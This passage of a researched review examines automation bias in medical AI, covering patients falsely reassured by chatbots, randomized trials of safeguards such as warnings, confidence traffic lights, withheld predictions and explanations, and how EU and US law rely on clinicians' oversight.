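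The scale adds no evidence that the effect exists. Ten experts rated whether its 12 questions were relevant and clearly worded, but no patient has answered them yet. In the question closest to false-reassurance anchoring, an AI attributes symptoms to nerves and a physician wants a heart scan. Patients must say whether they believe the physician's decision is in their best interest, so the question applies only to people who have already seen a physician. The researchers plan to try the scale on about 200 cardiology outpatients, so the trial will also miss people who stayed home because an AI reassured them.

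Other studies provide mixed evidence. Yan and colleagues cite a Chinese study in which people with more trust in AI were more likely to delay seeking care, but people who avoid doctors may come to trust AI for that reason. In Bean's experiment, people using LLMs were less likely than the control group to name serious conditions, but they were also less likely to name any relevant condition. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was. Users of two of the three models judged their cases slightly more urgent than the control group did, but the difference could have been due to chance. Some of Ding and Wang's interviewees said that an AI's warning had persuaded them to stop putting off a visit.

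Researchers could test this directly by giving all participants the same list of possible causes for chest tightness and asking what they think is wrong and whether they would see a doctor. Half would read that the list came from an AI, and half that it came from a nurse. If most people in both groups chose the harmless explanation and said they would not see a doctor, the list would be anchoring their judgment, but this would have little to do with AI.

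### Who can check the advice

A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can compare it with their own, examine the patient or order a test. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians became more accurate with an LLM's help but sometimes gave up a right answer for its wrong one. Their invitations hadn't mentioned that some of the LLM's answers would be wrong. Lay people have much less to compare an answer with, and Kopka's participants gained nothing from ChatGPT. The tasks were too different for a precise comparison, but medical training helps people use such advice, though it doesn't fully protect them from its errors.

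Patients do have the advantage of knowing their own symptoms. The woman with chest tightness can see at once if an LLM has overlooked that her pain stops when she rests, but she may not know that this detail points to angina. Some of Bean's participants steered a model away from a mistake, and one held back some symptoms to test whether its suggestions fitted them. Another relied on weaker evidence, explaining that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

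Checking an AI's advice is also much harder for a patient than for a doctor. A doctor may need only a few minutes to look something up, but a patient usually has to see a doctor. Ding and Wang's interviewees had turned to AI because of long waits, cost, embarrassment or difficulty getting time off work, so checking its answer with a doctor would mean facing the problems they were trying to avoid. Asking the AI again avoids those problems, but it may repeat its mistake. Yan and colleagues suspect that some patients even go home and check the doctor's plan against the AI that misled them.

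As with polyp software, false alarms are easier to notice than misses. A doctor can correct a false alarm, though the visit is wasted, but nobody reviews a false reassurance unless the patient starts to doubt it or gets worse.

Reviewing every reassurance an AI gives could take a lot of doctors' time. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask an AI about chest discomfort, and 50 of them have angina. The AI wrongly reassures five of the 50 and correctly reassures 760 of the other 950. A doctor would have to see all 765 reassured people to find the five, or 153 people for each missed case. Most people who stayed at home would have made a reasonable choice. The five could have protected themselves only if they had known which of their symptoms needed a doctor's attention regardless of the AI's advice.

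## Safeguards and how well they work

Clinicians are better placed than patients to catch an AI's mistakes, and a hospital can help them by changing when the AI's advice appears, what comes with it, or whether it appears at all. Researchers have tested several of these changes in randomized experiments, with mixed results. Even the safeguards that helped had drawbacks.

### Judging the case first

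Doctors who reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Patients and mock jurors also think better of doctors who work this way. The best test of whether this order improves decisions is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), in which 70 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Of these, 27 started with an opinion from a customized version of GPT-4. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references, then pasted their answers into the system along with the case. They could revise their answers after reading its response.

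The AI-first group scored three points higher overall, but the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16), although concerns about anchoring would suggest a lower score.

However, the trial is weak evidence about automation bias, because the AI was usually right and, on its own, scored far higher than physicians working without it. When advice is that good, the group that follows it more closely will tend to score higher, whether or not its members check the advice. To learn whether judging a case before seeing the AI's advice protects doctors from its errors, researchers would have to plant errors in the advice and compare the two orders.

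Even when the AI came second, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of 146 cases (8%), though they rose in 52. No group reviewed its answers without the AI, so a second look may account for some of the changes in both directions.

The order also affected the AI's answers. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group and found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI went second, but in 3% when it went first. The AI had instructions to disregard the doctor's answers. An AI that has read the doctor's opinion can't give a fully independent second opinion, so its agreement is weaker evidence that the doctor is right. Software could avoid this by analyzing the case without the doctor's answers and showing the result only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

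Judging first also takes time. The AI-second group averaged 688 seconds per case and the AI-first group 631, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six AI-second participants who had not always followed the instructions. Some had pasted in the case without their own answers, even though a member of the research team was running the session. Doctors on a busy ward would have more reason to skip the step.

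### Warnings

A warning takes much less effort to add, since it needs only a sentence on the screen. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested two kinds of warning in three experiments with 616 university students and online volunteers. Participants pretended to be clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which color was more common. An AI labeled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with the same 60–40 mix of colors. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

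In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. In the other two experiments, the warning was that AI systems can make mistakes and can be biased. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
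|---|---|---|
| 1: no accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | About 30% | About 28% |
| 2: general warning | About 17% | About 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The same general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. Warned participants there still made eight times as many errors as people who never had the AI. The warning may have done more to stop people repeating the AI's mistake once the AI was off, but the evidence for this is indirect. At that stage, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that had never used the AI, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

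Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy. The averages support that advice, but the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not statistically significant when the two were compared directly. Stating the error rate takes no extra effort, so a hospital might reasonably do it anyway.

Users who are warned that some of the advice is wrong still don't know which advice to distrust. In the first experiment, participants given no accuracy information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet they followed its bad advice more often than any other group. Like Skitka's students with the cockpit aid, they knew roughly how often it failed but didn't use that knowledge when they needed it.

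The task was artificial and so easy that people could do it almost perfectly alone. This makes their errors with the AI more striking, but it also hides a possible drawback of warnings. Participants did no worse on the samples that the AI got right, but they hadn't needed its help with those. A doctor facing a hard case might take a warning as a reason to reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

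No equivalent experiment has tested these warnings on clinicians. The closest evidence is discouraging. Physicians in Qazi's first trial had 20 hours of training in AI and still did worse when the advice contained errors.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

A confidence signal changes from case to case, so it can direct a doctor's attention to the advice most likely to be wrong. Qazi's group tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, released in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

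The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. The light depended on the average confidence of three LLMs that had assessed the recommendation. These were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which had also made the recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

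The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues helped only in the three altered cases, the gain in those cases was about 15 points. In the first trial, planted errors lowered scores by 11.6 points, or 14.0 after adjustment, so the cues may have offset between half and two-thirds of a loss that size. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and the second had no group that received error-free advice.

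The treatment group received both cues, so it is also unclear which one worked. Displaying the accuracy figure costs almost nothing, but the traffic light requires three more AI assessments of every recommendation. Testing each cue separately would show whether a hospital needs to pay for both.

### When the signal is wrong

The planted errors may have been unusually easy for the three judges to spot because the researchers, not the LLMs, had made them. A genuine mistake by ChatGPT-5.1 is harder to catch this way. If an unusual case misled the model once, it may well approve its own wrong answer when asked to judge it, and the other two may have the same weakness. The doctor would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

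Whether a warning signal helps doctors catch an AI's errors can depend on how many of those errors it flags. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI gives 100 wrong recommendations and doctors catch 40 of them without the signal. With it, they catch 70% of the errors it flags with a red light but only 10% of those it passes with a green light, because green reassures them. If the signal flags 80 of the 100 errors, doctors catch 58. If it flags 50, they catch 40, the same as without it, and if it flags fewer than 50, they catch fewer than 40. A red light on good advice also wastes the doctor's time and may lead the doctor to reject the advice.

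Some evidence suggests that displaying an AI's uncertainty reassures doctors. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn around diseased tissue on spine scans. When the software displayed its uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These measures don't show whether the physicians saved time by going straight to the doubtful areas, which would be a benefit, or by checking less.

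People can learn to correct for a misleading signal. In experiments by Li and Steyvers (2026), described in *Learning to Trust*, participants judged whether an AI's answers were right while seeing how confident it was. Its confidence could be too high, too low or reversed, meaning that it was wrong more often when it was more confident. Participants improved steadily in all these conditions. But they found out immediately after each judgment whether they had been right, and doctors seldom do. A hospital that uses a traffic-light signal would therefore need to check how often a green recommendation is wrong and tell its doctors.

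### Keeping the AI silent

Another possible safeguard is selective prediction, in which the AI shows a prediction only if it passes a reliability test, and otherwise the clinician decides without it. Developers have usually estimated the benefit with simulations, which assume that a clinician who gets no prediction decides exactly as if there were no AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. Each read nine cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, 125 clinicians saw the AI's predictions for all three conditions. The remaining 134 saw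 the message "the model defers to you" in place of any wrong prediction. Before starting, they had to confirm that the message meant the AI was making no prediction for or against the condition.

The table covers only the decisions on which the AI was wrong or withheld its prediction, and the matching decisions by clinicians working alone.

| | Clinician alone | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
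|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. If equal numbers of patients did and didn't need a treatment, these estimates suggest that withholding a wrong prediction instead of showing it would avoid 14 unneeded treatments for every additional one missed. But compared with having no AI, withholding wrong predictions didn't reduce either kind of error and significantly increased missed treatments, which may be the more dangerous error in respiratory failure.

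Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, much as breast screeners may treat an unmarked mammogram as clear. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention away from the condition without one. In an earlier conservation study, where the AI showed either its whole answer or nothing, leaving decisions to people did reduce the harm from its mistakes. A hospital could try the same approach by hiding all three predictions whenever one is unreliable, although clinicians would lose the two reliable ones.

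Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, but by only 2 among those who had. Experience may teach people what it means when an AI flags nothing. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically. Clinicians also always did the unaided cases first, so tiredness may have added to the errors in both AI groups.

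A real product would probably perform worse than this one. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. Software in a clinic would have to rely on its own estimate of how reliable it is, so it would still show wrong predictions that it rated as reliable.

### Explanations and visible reasoning

Explanations often make an AI's advice more convincing without making its mistakes easier to find, even though they give doctors reasoning to check. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction, and then its explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the prediction (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation, which did not further improve their accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes similar experiments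 by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, where longer explanations from an LLM raised people's confidence in its answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Image-based explanations also did little to help the clinicians whom Jabbour's biased model misled.

One reason may be that an explanation can mislead without containing a false statement. In the opening consultation, the software's explanation could have been that muscular pain is common and that the heart tracing looked normal. Both statements might be true, and a doctor who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong, but the explanation would have left out that the pain came with effort and stopped with rest.

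Some newer, agentic AI systems give users more to check by showing the steps they take on a case, such as searching the medical literature, running a clinical calculator or examining part of an image. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to evaluate answers to 315 cases that included images. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 model with its tools, the same model without them, and the older GPT-4o. The physicians did not know which system had produced each answer.

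They preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. Sometimes that preference was clearly justified. For a woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma, the version without tools recommended adenosine. The version with tools looked up whether adenosine was safe in asthma, found that it could dangerously narrow the airways, and chose another drug.

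But the version with tools answered only 35% of these difficult cases correctly. The physicians ranked its answer as the one they would most readily adopt in 154 cases, and 49 of those answers (32%) were wrong. Yan and colleagues count these 49 as over-reliance. They make up 24% of all the wrong answers from the version with tools. The equivalent figure for the version without tools was 27%, a difference that could be due to chance. Visible tool use therefore made the physicians more trusting without clearly making them better at spotting errors.

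The ranking is a crude measure of over-reliance, however. The physicians had to put one answer first even if all three were wrong, and someone ranking at random would put a third of a model's wrong answers first. The 24% doesn't measure how many wrong answers they would have used on a patient. They may also have preferred the version with tools partly because its answers were better, since the version without tools was right in only about 22% of cases.

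Explanations helped in one large experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without advice (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). A diagnosis with little or no explanation added 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses added 2.5, but either gain could have been due to chance. Length doesn't explain the advantage of step-by-step reasoning, because the lists were slightly longer.

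The radiologists who saw the reasoning also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave little explanation. That one extra case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points separating the two groups. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. A stronger test would give two groups the same diagnoses, right and wrong, and show the reasoning to only one group.

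### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output and override it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias.

These duties don't yet apply to medical AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, came into force in July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, have until 2 December 2027. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device makers,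 wanted regulators to apply the requirements through existing medical device law alone. It did not succeed, although makers of industrial AI won an exemption.

In the United States, many safeguards depend on whether software counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), software that analyzes a medical image or signal can't qualify for the exemption. The software in the opening consultation read a heart tracing, so it would be a device. To be exempt, software must also let health professionals review the basis for its recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

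Lawyers have interpreted the revision differently. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* says that the FDA dropped automation bias and urgent decisions as factors, which would let more software escape regulation. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that the FDA moved urgency to another part of the test. Software for urgent decisions may fail that part because a doctor in a hurry can't review its reasoning, and Covington expects the FDA to treat such software much as before. The guidance is more permissive about software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one is clinically appropriate. The National Law Review says that the FDA does not explain how it will decide whether only one is appropriate.

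### Whether doctors can do what the law expects

European law relies on the overseer's awareness of automation bias, and the American exemption relies on the doctor's opportunity to check. The experiments give reasons to doubt that either is enough for a doctor to catch the AI's errors. Vicente and Matute's third group of participants had read that AI makes mistakes, and they followed its wrong advice almost as often as people who hadn't. Skitka's students also made automation bias errors, even with an accurate gauge on the same screen.

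Regulators also cannot count on doctors to discover a faulty system as they use it. In a study by Vinas and colleagues, physicians immediately learned what happened to each of 60 patients, but most still did not notice that the AI's classification was worthless.

Human oversight can be useful even when it misses many errors. Suppose an AI is wrong once in 200 recommendations and a doctor reviews 20 a day. The doctor will see an error about every ten working days, with nothing to distinguish it from the correct recommendations. A doctor who catches half of these errors, roughly the rate in Choudhury's experiment, will let one through every 20 working days instead of every ten. That is an improvement if the doctor doesn't also reject too much good advice. But it is a poor reason to demand less of the developer, and Vicente and Matute warn that misplaced faith in human oversight can make companies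 less accountable for the harm their systems cause.

Current laws don't define adequate supervision or the skills it takes. One possible standard is the share of errors that reviewers catch. A hospital could measure this by occasionally giving its doctors old cases with advice it knows to be wrong, so that no current patient is at risk. If they caught only three in ten errors, the hospital would know that their sign-off on the AI's recommendations was a weak safeguard, and that they needed more time, better signals or a different way of working.
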